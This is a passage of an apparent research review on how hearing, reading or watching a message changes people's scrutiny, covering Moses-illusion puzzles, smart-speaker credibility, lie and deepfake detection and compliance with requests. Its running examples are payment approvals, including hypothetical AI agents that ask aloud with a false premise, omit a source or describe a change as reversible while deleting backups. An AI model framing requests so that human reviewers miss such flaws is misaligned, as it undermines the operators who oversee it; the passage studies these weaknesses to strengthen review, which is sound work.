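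Memory load is harder to assess as an explanation. Geipel and Keysar argue against it because listeners did as well as readers on most of the control problems, and because earlier research found that people often remember short spoken sequences better than written ones. Brown found the same in a surprise test on the last three words, in which listeners recalled 2.83 on average and readers 2.57. But Brown also cites a study in which people's pupils widened more when they heard arithmetic and memory tasks than when they saw them, which is a sign of greater mental effort.

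The control problems are a weak test of memory load because nearly everyone could answer the question about Rudolph without keeping several facts in mind. A person can also remember every word of a riddle and still have too little attention left to question the obvious answer. Memory load may explain some of the difference, even though listeners do not simply forget what they heard.

Geipel and Keysar favour an explanation based on habit. Children pick up speech without lessons and people mostly use it informally, whereas reading takes years of instruction and people use it for schoolwork and official documents. A written problem might therefore prompt a more analytic approach, even if the reader has no more time than a listener.

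The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the trivia experiment, how much people said they enjoyed hard thinking or trusted their intuition did not explain the effect of the channel. If reading creates an analytic frame of mind, that frame of mind might also last for a while. Brown's listeners did worse than readers on a written reflection test afterwards (70% against 81%), but they were also older, and the difference was significant only among people over 25. Geipel and Keysar gave a similar test after the syllogisms and found no significant difference (63% and 68%).

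Noticing a mistake doesn't depend entirely on slow analysis, either. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) found that people lose some confidence in their wrong answers to such questions even when they have little chance to deliberate, so they seem to sense that something is off. A listener may have the same feeling but no time to find its source before the speaker moves on, which would again make pace important.

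### When the decision involves money

Shopping experiments more closely resemble approving a request, because the listener accepts or declines an offer. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) compared voicebots, automated assistants that people talk to, with screens in eleven studies. In one, people imagined ordering a tablet and chose between two-day delivery for $11.75 and 14-day delivery for $2.75. Among those who used a voicebot, 51.9% chose the faster delivery, compared with 23.8% of those who had the same dialogue with a text chatbot. When people spent real money on coffee and snacks, 74.1% of voicebot users paid for the larger offer, compared with 60.0% of those who read the offer (p = .051).

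Another of the studies suggests why. After choosing between two boxes of chocolates, people answered questions about the prices and flavours. On average, voicebot users got 1.35 price questions right and readers got 2.47, but both groups got 1.51 flavour questions right. Hearing about the offer seems to have weakened people's grasp of the numbers but not of the attractive details. In a supplementary study, listening caused the effect and speaking did not.

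The effect did not extend to live human callers. When research assistants read the voicebot's script over an audio call, 39.5% of people chose the faster delivery, compared with 62.9% of those who used the voicebot. In another study, the figures were 19.6% with a human, 26.3% on a web page and 45.3% with Alexa. This is evidence against a general rule that hearing an offer makes people accept it. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of dealing with a rigid machine, and they expect that effort to fall as voicebots improve. The result may therefore not hold for a voice agent that converses fluently.

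Listeners can also be harder to persuade. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz describes an experiment in which people tried to reorder a snack bar that was out of stock. The shop offered a larger, more nutritious substitute with higher customer ratings, and listeners accepted it less often than readers did. In a follow-up, listeners were helped by an offer that spelled out the comparison, such as how many more grams of protein the new product had. In the fifteen experiments of *Not-so Easy Listening*, people who shopped by voice chose the recommended item more often but also put off choosing more often.

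In both cases, listeners gave less weight to facts that they had to compare, so the results are less contradictory than they look. The voicebot users had to compare prices, which counted against the upgrade, while the snack buyers had to compare the advantages of the substitute.

In a fraudulent payment request, people can follow the story that a supplier has changed banks without comparing it with anything, but they have to compare the account number with the one on file. If people handle approvals as they handle purchases, a spoken request would make the fraud more likely to succeed. A good request justified by its figures might do worse when spoken, because the listener would be more likely to put it off.

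### From puzzles to approval requests

An approval request can contain a false premise, much as the Moses question does. Suppose an AI agent asks aloud, "Should I send the March payment to the supplier's new account?" The question presupposes that the supplier has a new account. An operator who considers only whether the March payment is due accepts that premise, the most dangerous part of the request, without checking it. The trivia experiment suggests that operators would notice a false premise more often if they read the request. It also suggests that their handling of ordinary requests would not reveal that they miss more false premises when listening, because people handled questions without false premises equally well in both channels.

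The effect is unlikely to be the same size for real payment requests. A third of the trivia questions had a false premise, and the instructions warned people to look for mistakes, whereas bad payment requests are rare and usually come without a warning. Participants also lost nothing if they answered wrongly, and they could not offend anyone by rejecting a question. They heard recordings of neutral voices, which they could not interrupt, so the puzzles cannot show what happens in a live conversation or on a video call. They also do not show whether people find an answer more credible when a machine speaks it, which researchers have tested separately with smart speakers.

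The right answers also come from different sources. Most people who miss the mistake about Moses know the story of Noah and only have to recall it, but a manager has to look up a supplier's account number in a file. That might reduce the advantage of a written request, since the file is in writing whether the request is written or spoken. Or it might increase the advantage, because a listener has to remember the digits or write them down before comparing them.

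Finally, the experiments excluded many of the people who paid too little attention. A manager with sixty unread emails may skim a payment request or approve it from the subject line. The advantage of careful reading over careful listening is weak evidence of how that manager would handle the same request by phone.

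## Experiments in which a smart speaker gave wrong answers

People who solve riddles in an experiment know that the questions may be tricky, but people who ask a smart speaker a question usually expect a true answer. Managers usually expect a payment request to be genuine in much the same way. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) studied how people react when a smart speaker's answer is wrong.

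Two online experiments used the same design, one with 399 people living in Germany and the other with 398. Each participant received six answers from a supposedly new service called Yoursearch. One group read each answer as a single search result, and the other heard the same words in the voice of Amazon's Alexa. Three answers were right, such as the one on how to stop a nosebleed, and three contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one.

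Some answers cited a credible source such as a public authority, some cited a weak one such as a lifestyle magazine, and some cited none. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. The average of the three ratings was the answer's credibility score. Gaiser and Utz explained the purpose of the study only at the end.

The table shows how much higher the listeners' scores were than the readers', in points on the seven-point scale, with Cohen's d in brackets.

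| Answers compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.22 (d = 0.26) | 0.21 (d = 0.25) |
| The three wrong ones | 0.32 (d = 0.24) | 0.32 (d = 0.23) |
| Those with no source | 0.42 (d = 0.34) | 0.33 (d = 0.27) |

All these differences are statistically significant but small. The d values can't be compared between rows, because the first row apparently uses each person's average score, and averages vary less than scores for single answers.

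### Believing more and noticing less

The overall difference in credibility is weak evidence about how carefully people scrutinized the answers. Half of the answers were right, and believing a right answer more firmly is not a mistake. If listeners had added a fifth of a point to every score, they would still have told right answers from wrong ones as well as readers did. Such a shift might be leniency, but even that is uncertain because participants didn't have to accept or reject any answer.

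The gap between scores for right and wrong answers is more informative, because a person who notices an error should give a lower score. In the second experiment, readers gave right answers an average of 5.84 and wrong answers 5.24, a gap of 0.60. Listeners gave them 5.94 and 5.56, a gap of 0.38. In the first experiment, the gaps estimated with Gaiser and Utz's statistical model were 0.57 for readers and 0.36 for listeners. The difference in gaps between readers and listeners was significant in both experiments.

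Dividing this gap by the spread of the scores gives a rough counterpart of d′. The published averages for the second experiment give about 0.47 for readers and 0.33 for listeners. If the scores followed bell curves, a reader would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 63% of the time, and a listener about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, and listening made this slightly worse. Even readers rated the wrong answers well above the middle of the scale.

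The rating scale could explain part of the effect. Listeners already rated right answers nearly 6 out of 7, so if speech raised all scores, wrong answers had more room to rise. The gap between right and wrong answers would then shrink even if listeners noticed just as many errors. An experiment in which people had to approve or refuse each answer would largely avoid this problem.

Every participant also seems to have received wrong answers to the same questions. Speech may have made advice about wolves more convincing than advice about nosebleeds for some reason unrelated to its accuracy. A later study by Utz and other colleagues, described below, removed this second problem.

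### Missing sources and uninterested listeners

Listeners did pay attention to the sources they heard. In the first experiment, a weak source, compared with a credible one, lowered credibility by 0.40 points among listeners and 0.35 among readers. Readers also found answers with no source less convincing than answers with a credible source (5.37 against 5.65), while listeners rated the two about the same (5.79 and 5.80).

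In the second experiment, listeners again rated answers without a source as highly as those with a credible one. But this time readers did too (5.58 and 5.60), and the overall test for a difference between the channels was not significant (p = .17). A table in the paper gives a significant result for missing sources specifically, which is hard to reconcile with that test. So the evidence that listeners overlook a missing source more than readers do is weaker than the evidence about errors.

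If the finding is real, it matters for requests that omit relevant information. For example, an AI agent might ask aloud to pay a supplier's new account without saying where it got the account number. The operator would probably react if the agent cited an unverified email, but might not notice a missing source.

Gaiser and Utz also write in their abstract that errors and missing sources mattered less in speech "especially for participants with less topic involvement", but their results support a narrower claim. They measured involvement with questions such as whether the information was relevant to the participant's life. In the first experiment, the channel affected reactions to a missing source more among less involved participants. The second experiment did not confirm this (p = .69).

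Gaiser and Utz had predicted that involved people would react more strongly to wrong answers, but in the first experiment the less involved people did. They suggest that involved people may have skimmed information they thought they already knew. Participants rated an answer's relevance afterwards, so believing it may instead have led them to judge it more relevant to their lives. Either way, these experiments do not show that a bored operator would miss more errors by ear than an interested one.

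### Speech or conversation

Unlike a search result, a smart speaker talks aloud and seems to take part in a conversation. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of these two features in experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Some participants watched videos of a person asking Alexa questions. Others watched screen recordings in which ChatGPT appeared to type the same answers, and a third group read them on a page that looked like Wikipedia. The second experiment also included versions without brand names, and removing the names made no significant difference.

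Every question had a right and a wrong version of the answer, and different people received each version. Some errors were contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject. One answer recommended making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes another that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients do not have them. An approval request can contradict itself in the same way, for instance if an agent describes a change as reversible and later mentions that it will delete the backups.

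In both experiments, people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they heard Alexa than when they read the static page (p < .001 and p = .008). The results for typed answers were less consistent. In the first experiment, people who read typed answers did better than those who heard spoken ones and about as well as those who read the static page. In the second, they did worse than those who read the static page and about as well as those who heard spoken answers.

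Anderl and colleagues conclude that speech and a conversational style each make errors harder to detect. The results for typed text only partly support this, because they found its disadvantage in just one experiment. The text also appeared on the screen at the machine's pace, so conversational style may not have been the only cause of the disadvantage.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, a text-only experiment, gives more support to the idea that style matters. People found false health information more credible when it was presented as a conversation with a chatbot than as an article. False information in a discussion forum had a similar advantage over the article. Averaged over true and false texts, the chatbot and the article did not differ significantly in credibility, so the format mainly affected how people judged false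 texts. People may therefore scrutinize a written request less in a chat window than on a form.

Anderl and colleagues' participants found speech harder to follow than either kind of text, but they did not report more mental effort. Both Alexa and ChatGPT gave a stronger impression of an intelligent being, or social presence, than the static page did, but Alexa's voice did not give a stronger impression than ChatGPT's text. Social presence may help explain why people believe a conversational answer, but it cannot easily explain why they believed Alexa more than ChatGPT in the first experiment.

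When asked which sources they trusted in general, participants rated online encyclopedias highest, but they found the same answers more credible when Alexa gave them.

A conversation can also draw attention to missing information. In an experiment from *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant, based on either a conversation or a page styled like the review site Yelp. When the restaurant's inspection grade was missing, those who received the conversation reacted more negatively and were more likely to mention the grade when explaining their decision. They were even more likely to mention it if the conversation included a pause.

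This seems to contradict Gaiser and Utz's finding about missing sources. One difference is that a pause makes an omission noticeable, whereas Alexa's answers sounded complete without a source. Diners also have an obvious reason to care about an inspection grade, while few people expect a smart speaker to explain how it knows the number of bones in the body. Listeners may be more likely to notice that information is missing when they expected to hear it.

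### Why other experiments found no advantage for speech

Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021), in *Seeing Is Believing*, showed false news stories to 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna. Each person received one story on WhatsApp as text, audio or video. One story claimed that a factory was making rice out of plastic, and another used slowed-down audio to make a politician seem drunk. On a seven-point scale, average credibility was 4.58 for video, 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. Video was rated significantly more credible than audio or text, which did not differ significantly.

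This result is compatible with Gaiser and Utz's, because with about 60 people per format, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 0.2 points between audio and text. When asked directly, 33% of readers, 48% of listeners and 58% of video viewers said they thought their story was real. Every story was false, however, so the experiment cannot show whether people were worse at telling real stories from false ones in some formats or just more willing to believe any story.

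The participants' explanations suggest why audio was less persuasive than video. Viewers of the plastic rice story saw what looked like rice coming out of a machine. Audio could offer similar evidence only when a voice was part of the story. Some listeners believed the story about the politician because they recognised his voice, while others rejected it because the voice did not sound like his. A manager who knows the purchasing director well might likewise be suspicious of a poor voice clone.

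People who cared about the topic found the stories more credible as text or audio, while less involved people found them more credible as video. The realism heuristic helped explain the effect of video only among the less involved people.

Studies of product recommendations conflict more directly with Gaiser and Utz's findings. In *Is voice really persuasive?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022) had 450 people use a text assistant or one of two voice assistants. Participants found the text assistant more human-like, which improved their attitude to the brand and made them more willing to buy. In a 2021 conference version, a text assistant led to less cognitive processing than a voice assistant. The 2022 article reports that voice was more demanding, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

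For *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people a recommendation through a smart speaker, through a phone's voice assistant or as text on a phone. Here too, people found text the most persuasive, and those who heard the smart speaker were the most worried about security.

The task probably explains some of the disagreement. An assistant that recommends a product has an obvious motive, unlike one that explains appendicitis, and Levine's truth-default theory holds that obvious motives prompt suspicion. Approval requests may fall between the two, since the assistant is asking for something but the request usually looks like routine work. If so, speech might do more harm when the requests are familiar and the operator has no reason to suspect persuasion.

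The studies also measured different things. Attitudes to a brand do not show whether anyone noticed a false statement. People also do not necessarily check a message carefully when it takes more effort to process, so Ischen and colleagues' finding that voice requires more processing is consistent with listeners noticing fewer errors. Their finding about awareness of persuasion is harder to reconcile with the view that speech makes people less wary.

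### Better voices and different accents

Voice quality may explain other differences between studies. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) tested synthetic speech whose prosody (rhythm, stress and pitch) reflected which information was new to the listener and which was already known. This voice was more persuasive than text, and impressions of human-likeness and personalisation accounted for the effect. Ischen and colleagues had found that text seemed more human-like than voice, possibly because the voice they tested was less natural.

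If a human-like voice makes people more willing to believe what they hear, speaking agents will gain influence as their voices improve. But a clear voice that stresses the right words is also easier to follow, which might help people notice mistakes. Even with a better voice, listeners still couldn't look back at an earlier sentence, as readers can.

Accent may also affect how well listeners tell right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment with answers adapted partly from Gaiser and Utz's, 199 American students heard synthetic voices with American or British accents. They rated right answers about 12 points out of 100 more accurate than wrong ones when the accent was American, but only 8 points more accurate when it was British. This result is tentative, because accent had no significant effect on the gaps between right and wrong answers in believability and authenticity. Students who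 rarely used voice assistants also rated answers in a British accent as more accurate overall, while regular users did not.

In some experiments with human speakers, people were less likely to believe trivia from a speaker with a foreign accent, but several others found no effect of accent. A firm that tests one synthetic voice should therefore be cautious about applying the results to another.

Newer research on AI voices leaves much of this unsettled. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) reports that written explanations convey more information for the effort they require, while spoken ones bring trust closer to an AI system's actual accuracy. But these results come from a simulation with 360 synthetic data points and no human participants. The simulation shows what follows from assumptions about listeners and readers,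 so it is not evidence of how either group behaves.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied people in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, but their experiment did not compare speech with text. They use "modality" to mean whether an AI corrects a human adviser automatically or only when asked.

In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people and told two groups different things about its origin. Those who knew that AI had produced it felt less need to check the facts. The experiment was small, included no written version of the podcast and relied on what people said they felt. Still, it casts some doubt on the idea that listeners become more careful once they know a voice is synthetic.

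Gaiser continued this work in a doctoral thesis, defended in March 2026. According to her institute's summary, IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), people rarely question a smart speaker's answers. She suggests interactive functions to help them verify what they hear, but these would work only if people used them "instead of simply accepting the initial spoken answer". Few people may use them unprompted. In Anderl and colleagues' first experiment, only 44 of 600 people said they had looked anything up online, and the share did not differ significantly between speech and text.

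## Detecting lies and fakes in text, audio and video

Some bad requests come from people trying to deceive the reviewer. The purchasing director might invent an invoice to steal from the firm, and the manager would have to notice that a real colleague is lying. Or a criminal might call using a clone of the director's voice, as has already happened in payment frauds, and the manager would have to notice that the voice is fake.

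Detecting lies and detecting fakes call for different clues. A liar may contradict an earlier statement or leave out details. A cloned voice may have an odd rhythm even when its script is flawless, and a fake face may have lips that do not match the words. Extra cues have done little to help people catch liars, but they have helped people recognise deepfakes, which are AI-generated recordings of things that people never said or did. However, much of the evidence for this benefit comes from fakes made with tools from 2023 or earlier.

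### Whether a real person is lying

People who judge whether a stranger is lying are right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) cites this figure and an analysis of 158 possible signs of deception, nearly 75% of which had no connection with lying. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often. These are among the better signs, and a transcript preserves both. Many people look for averted eyes and fidgeting instead, so Bogaard and colleagues expected them to do worst on video.

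They used recordings of 14 people who each gave one true and one invented account of a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. Each of 246 participants then judged four true and four invented accounts in a single format, either audio, transcript or video with sound. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from the average rates.

| Channel | Lies judged to be lies | Truths judged to be lies | d′ | c |
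|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 39.5% | 41.2% | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Audio | 39.3% | 39.3% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Video with sound | 36.6% | 41.8% | −0.13 | 0.27 |

The participants could not tell lies from truths in any channel, and they were about equally inclined to believe what they were told in all three. The negative d′ values are probably due to chance. The channel had no significant effect on accuracy or credibility ratings.

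This is only weak evidence that the channel doesn't affect sensitivity. If people cannot do a task at all, taking away a cue can hardly make them worse. The result for leniency is more informative, because c could have moved in either direction but didn't. However, the accounts averaged only about 95 seconds, which Bogaard and colleagues suggest may have left little time for visual distractions to do any harm.

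Some earlier experiments did find more leniency in richer channels. In *Heuristics and modalities in determining truth versus deception*, Burgoon, Blair and Strom (2005) found that truth bias was strongest with video, weaker with audio and weakest with text. For *Cognitive Biases and Nonverbal Cue Availability in Detecting Deception* (2008), the same researchers had people watch, hear or read an interview with a suspect in a mock theft. They examined three further biases: relying too much on what one can see (visual bias), trusting people who seem honest, whatever they say (demeanour bias), and taking unusual behaviour as a sign of deceit (expectancy violation bias). The biases were most evident when the suspect was lying and observers had the full video. Those observers even found liars more credible than truth-tellers, while people who only heard the interview told the two apart best. The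 2005 paper had not found audio to be the most accurate channel, so audio's advantage is less certain.

A few charming liars can produce such a result. If demeanour varies between people as much as Levine's truth-default theory holds, one experiment with a handful of speakers might find that video helps liars, and another with different speakers might find the opposite. Published results do vary in this way. Bogaard and colleagues cite one experiment in which transcripts produced the truth bias, and an earlier one of their own in which transcripts did so for police officers but not for other people.

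In the University of Nottingham doctoral thesis *Deception and communication media*, Brundell (2013) also found a truth bias but little consistent evidence that it differed between channels. People detected lies better from audio alone than from audio with video. They also detected some lies from transcripts, though typically less successfully than from richer channels.

Brundell then tested whether the advantage of audio came from the listener or the speaker. He took a small set of messages from two speakers, removed the picture from some and added it to others. Two speakers are too few to settle the question, but how easily people detected the lies depended on how the speaker had recorded them, not on how the judges received them. Perhaps people lie more carefully when they know that someone will see them. If so, a manager who switches off the picture during a video call would gain little,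 because the caller has already adapted to the camera.

A reviewer trying to detect lies apparently needs the words or the voice, and gains no measurable advantage from also seeing the face. *The Effects of Communication Media and Culture on Deception Detection Accuracy*, by George, Gupta and colleagues, describes an experiment in which students in the United States, Spain and India exaggerated their merits in a scholarship application and then answered questions about it. The researchers treated anything missing from a student's résumé as false. They cut the interviews into sets of 32 segments, half of them honest, and divided each set equally among text, audio, silent video and video with sound. In an article for LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics, George reports that judges did worse with silent video and equally well with the other three.

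Seeing a speaker's face may even distract people from the voice. For *Towards a Greater Understanding of the Use of Nonverbal Cues to Deception*, George, Mills and colleagues asked 132 people in New Zealand and Jamaica to judge whether speakers were lying in interviews in Spanish and Hindi, which the judges did not understand. With full video, the judges relied mostly on a few visible signs, such as averted eyes, and paid less attention to vocal pitch, a more reliable cue. However, the cues available to them did not affect how often they judged correctly.

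### Lies in live conversation

Most of these judges watched, heard or read recorded statements, whereas a manager on a call can ask questions and the caller can react. Studies of live exchanges give some evidence in favour of richer channels. Face to face, people usually catch highly motivated liars more often than unmotivated ones, apparently because the emotional strain shows. In *The Motivational Enhancement Effect*, Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha found that this did not hold in text chat, where people failed to notice deception by highly motivated partners. A criminal trying to get €48,000 is motivated, but one who makes such calls every day may feel little strain.

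People may also be less suspicious in a rich channel. In *Task performance under deceptive conditions* (2005), 108 people in teams of three played a game about planning air strikes, in which the players had conflicting goals. Those who played face to face perceived less deception than those who used text chat. Because this finding measures suspicion rather than accuracy, the face-to-face players may have been less alert, or their teammates may have been more honest.

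Warning people about deception may matter more than the channel. In a 2004 experiment, applicants for a fictitious scholarship lied during live interviews over one of three computer-based channels. They were extremely successful at deceiving interviewers in all three, and only interviewers who had been warned had a realistic chance of uncovering the lies. The warned interviewers raised no more false alarms than the others, so the warning seems to have made them better at telling lies from truth rather than just more suspicious. This fits Levine's idea that people do not look for deceit until something prompts them to.

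### Where people choose to lie

A reviewer's suspicion of a channel should also depend on how often people lie in it. In *Deception and Design*, Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie asked students to record their conversations and lies for seven days. The 28 who followed the instructions reported 1,198 interactions and 310 lies. On average they lied in 37% of phone calls, 27% of face-to-face conversations, 21% of instant-messaging exchanges and 14% of emails.

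Hancock and colleagues attribute this to three features of a channel. Most lies are unplanned answers to awkward questions, so live conversation creates more opportunities to lie. People are also more willing to lie when the channel keeps no record and when the other person cannot see what they are doing. A phone call has all three features, whereas an email leaves a record and gives its writer time to avoid the awkward question.

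These rates are unreliable, partly because the students reported only nine lies by email. The students also recorded every interaction that contained a lie, but recorded other interactions only if they lasted at least ten minutes. This probably exaggerated the rates, and may have done so more for some channels than others. Most of the lies were minor. Lies told by email were more planned than lies told face to face (6.3 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale), and fraud is usually planned.

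In Rockmann and Northcraft's social dilemma games, by contrast, people were least honest by email, but Hancock's students mostly told small lies in conversation. When people imagine planning a lie at work, they seem to prefer a rich channel. In *Lying at Work*, George and Carlson (2010) gave participants four scenarios in which they would deceive a colleague or a stranger about a minor cost variance or a serious mistake, and participants preferred to do it face to face in all four. A manager therefore has no firm reason to think that phone or video requests contain fewer lies than email requests.

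### Whether the speaker is real

Richer channels have helped much more when people had to spot fabricated recordings. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. Most of the material came from 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half real and half fabricated.

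In the first experiment, 501 people judged the speeches in various formats. Actors imitated the presidents' voices for the fakes. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each answer whether they were right. The third experiment, with 1,006 people, used synthetic voices based on the presidents' own. These participants did not know how many speeches were fake and received no feedback until the end.

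| Format | Accuracy with imitated voices | Accuracy with synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People judged more accurately in both experiments when they had more cues, so lifelike messages do not always weaken scrutiny. But the advantage of audio over a transcript was 24 percentage points with imitated voices and only 7 with synthetic ones. The missing feedback may explain part of the drop. The second experiment compares the two kinds of voice more cleanly, because the same 302 people saw videos with both. They caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice, and they wrongly doubted 14% of the real videos of the presidents. That gives a d′ of about 2.03 for imitated voices and 1.66 for synthetic ones.

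The manager can compare the account number in a written payment request with the one on file. A reader of an invented speech can only judge whether it sounds like something the president would say, so the poor results for transcripts do not show that a written payment request is hard to check.

In their third experiment, Groh and colleagues also varied the number of fakes, showing some participants 4 among 20 speeches and others 16. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but when fakes were rare, people caught about 6 percentage points more of them and wrongly doubted about 7 points more of the real speeches. Participants may have assumed that roughly half the speeches were fake and answered accordingly. Reviewers of ordinary payments are more likely to assume that nearly everything is genuine.

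The fifth experiment comes closer to that situation. Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each clip or quotation, without telling them about fakes. Raters then checked whether the answers expressed any suspicion of fabrication.

| Format | Fakes that aroused suspicion | Real speeches that aroused suspicion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.21 |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.24 |
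| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% | 1.10 |

Video still helped considerably, although participants voiced no suspicion about two in three fakes. Audio barely helped. Participants voiced suspicion of synthetic speech more often than of fabricated text, but they also suspected real speech somewhat more often than real text, so the calculated sensitivity is almost the same for both. Some participants may have had doubts that they did not write down. This comparison is more relevant to a manager who answers the phone without expecting fraud, and it gives little reason to rely on hearing to detect a fake voice.

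### A real face with a false voice

The fourth experiment tested how seeing a speaker's face affects people's judgments when the picture is genuine and only the voice may be fake. Groh and colleagues took 16 real speeches and, for half of the trials, replaced the president's voice with that of an actor speaking the same words. The 206 participants judged whether they were hearing the president or an actor, either from the sound alone or from the sound with the video.

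With sound alone, people identified the actor 84.8% of the time and mistook the president for an actor 24.4% of the time. With video, the figures were 74.9% and 15.6%. Seeing the face made people more willing to believe every voice, real or fake (c rose from −0.17 to 0.17), but no better at telling them apart (d′ barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.68). Listener A in the invented example near the start shows the same pattern, which the realism heuristic predicts.

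The experiment also shows why video can help in one case and mislead in another. In the other experiments, software had altered the speakers' lips, and people could notice the flaws. The video here had no such flaws, and seeing the face still made the voice more believable. Groh and colleagues used actors rather than voice clones here, so the size of the shift may differ for a fully synthetic caller.

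### More believable, barely more persuasive

A person can believe that the director made a request without agreeing with it. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured belief and agreement separately in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. In two experiments, 7,609 Americans responded to messages drawn from 72 political advertisements and popular videos about COVID-19. For each message, people watched the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or received nothing.

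People who watched a video were more inclined than those who read the transcript to believe that the events had taken place, for example that Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. Video moved people's own opinions by only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations more than the transcript did. Across the clips, video's largest advantage in persuasion was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief.

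For the payment request, this suggests that a video call would mainly affect whether the manager believes the caller is the purchasing director, and would do little to convince the manager that the firm owes the money. But in many firms a request from the director is reason enough to pay, so a manager who believes the caller is the director needs no further persuasion. Video might also sway the manager more than it shifts political opinions, which are hard to change in any format, because a manager seldom has a strong opinion about a supplier's bank details.

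### When a machine can supply the cues

People have probably become worse at recognising synthetic voices as the voices have improved. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), 529 listeners caught 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In 2025, Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported that listeners identified AI-generated voices as fake only about 60% of the time. Listeners also judged a clone and a recording of the person it copied to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. Lavan and colleagues, also in 2025, found that listeners judged 58% of voice clones and 62% of real voices to be human.

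Lavan's figures correspond to a catch rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 38%, or a d′ of about 0.10. At those rates, a manager who refused every request from a voice that sounded artificial would miss more than half of the clones and turn away more than a third of the genuine callers. The manager has an advantage over these listeners, who were judging strangers, because someone who has worked with the director for years may notice a wrong turn of phrase. But the listeners knew that some of the voices were artificial.

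Video may stay harder to fake than audio, because a forger has to get the voice, the face and the timing right together. But *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) notes that fakes can be hard for viewers to detect when the synthetic speech closely matches the lips, and cites a study in which people were more vulnerable to video deepfakes than to audio ones. The software that Groh and colleagues used worked best on a person who faces the camera and is already speaking, which is how most people appear on a video call. They did not test face swaps, in which software replaces one person's face with another's. A live swap may be easier to expose than a recording, since the manager can ask the caller to turn sideways, but better software could remove the flaw this test relies on.

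Research on detection tends to lag behind the tools for making fakes. For example, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) studied how people judge deepfake videos, and its clips included one of Jeremy Corbyn endorsing Boris Johnson for prime minister, an office Johnson left in 2022. High accuracy on such clips is weak evidence that a manager would spot a current fake.

Suppose the manager's only evidence is the sound of the voice, d′ is 0.10, and the costs are still €100 for a false stop and €48,000 for a miss. If one request in a thousand is bad, the formula for the best threshold gives a c of about 7, so the manager should approve the payment however strange the voice sounds. If one in twenty is bad, the best c is about −32, so the manager should refuse however natural it sounds. In both cases the voice is such a weak cue that it should have practically no influence on the decision,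 which should depend on how common fraud is and how much money is at stake.

Yet a voice or face can keep influencing people after it stops being good evidence, as the genuine footage did in Groh's fourth experiment. Extra cues could then do more harm than good on the question of who is calling. A live call can still help with the other questions if the manager asks for facts that the firm's own records can confirm, since a criminal can copy the director's voice perfectly without knowing what those records contain.

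## Requests made by email, by phone and in person

A manager can suspect that a payment request is wrong and still approve it, because the director is waiting on the phone and refusing would be awkward. Experiments that only ask people what they believe cannot detect this. Studies of compliance are better suited to detecting it, because they record what people do when asked for something.

### Asking strangers for a favour

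Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 university students each ask ten strangers to fill in a personality questionnaire. Some students approached people on campus, while others sent emails from their own university accounts, using a script as similar as possible. In a second study, 60 requesters each asked seven people who had already agreed to fill in a short questionnaire for $1 to proofread a document for nothing. Before asking, the students in both studies guessed how many people would agree.

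| Favour and channel | Expected to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, in person | 51% | 72% |
| Questionnaire, email | 55% | 2% |
| Proofreading, in person | 63% | 78% |
| Proofreading, email | 59% | 35% |

The students expected email to work about as well as asking in person. In the first study, about 186 of the 260 people approached on campus agreed, while 190 emails produced about four completed questionnaires. People were 34 times as likely to agree in person as by email.

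Most recipients of the emails probably ignored them rather than considering the request and refusing it. The measures also differed slightly. The students on campus recorded each answer on a tally sheet, but an emailed request counted as a success only if the recipient completed the questionnaire online. The university's ethics board eventually halted the study because it worried that students were spamming each other. The figure of 34 is a poor guide to payment approvals, because a manager whose job is to process payments can't treat invoices as spam.

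The proofreading study is more informative because it counted only people who had responded to the first request. People were still more than twice as likely to agree in person. But only 44 of the 210 people who received an email completed the paid questionnaire, and Roghanizad and Bohns drew repeatedly from those 44 to simulate a full sample. A technician also sent the emails in one batch from a fictitious address, so the requesters in the email group never contacted anyone themselves.

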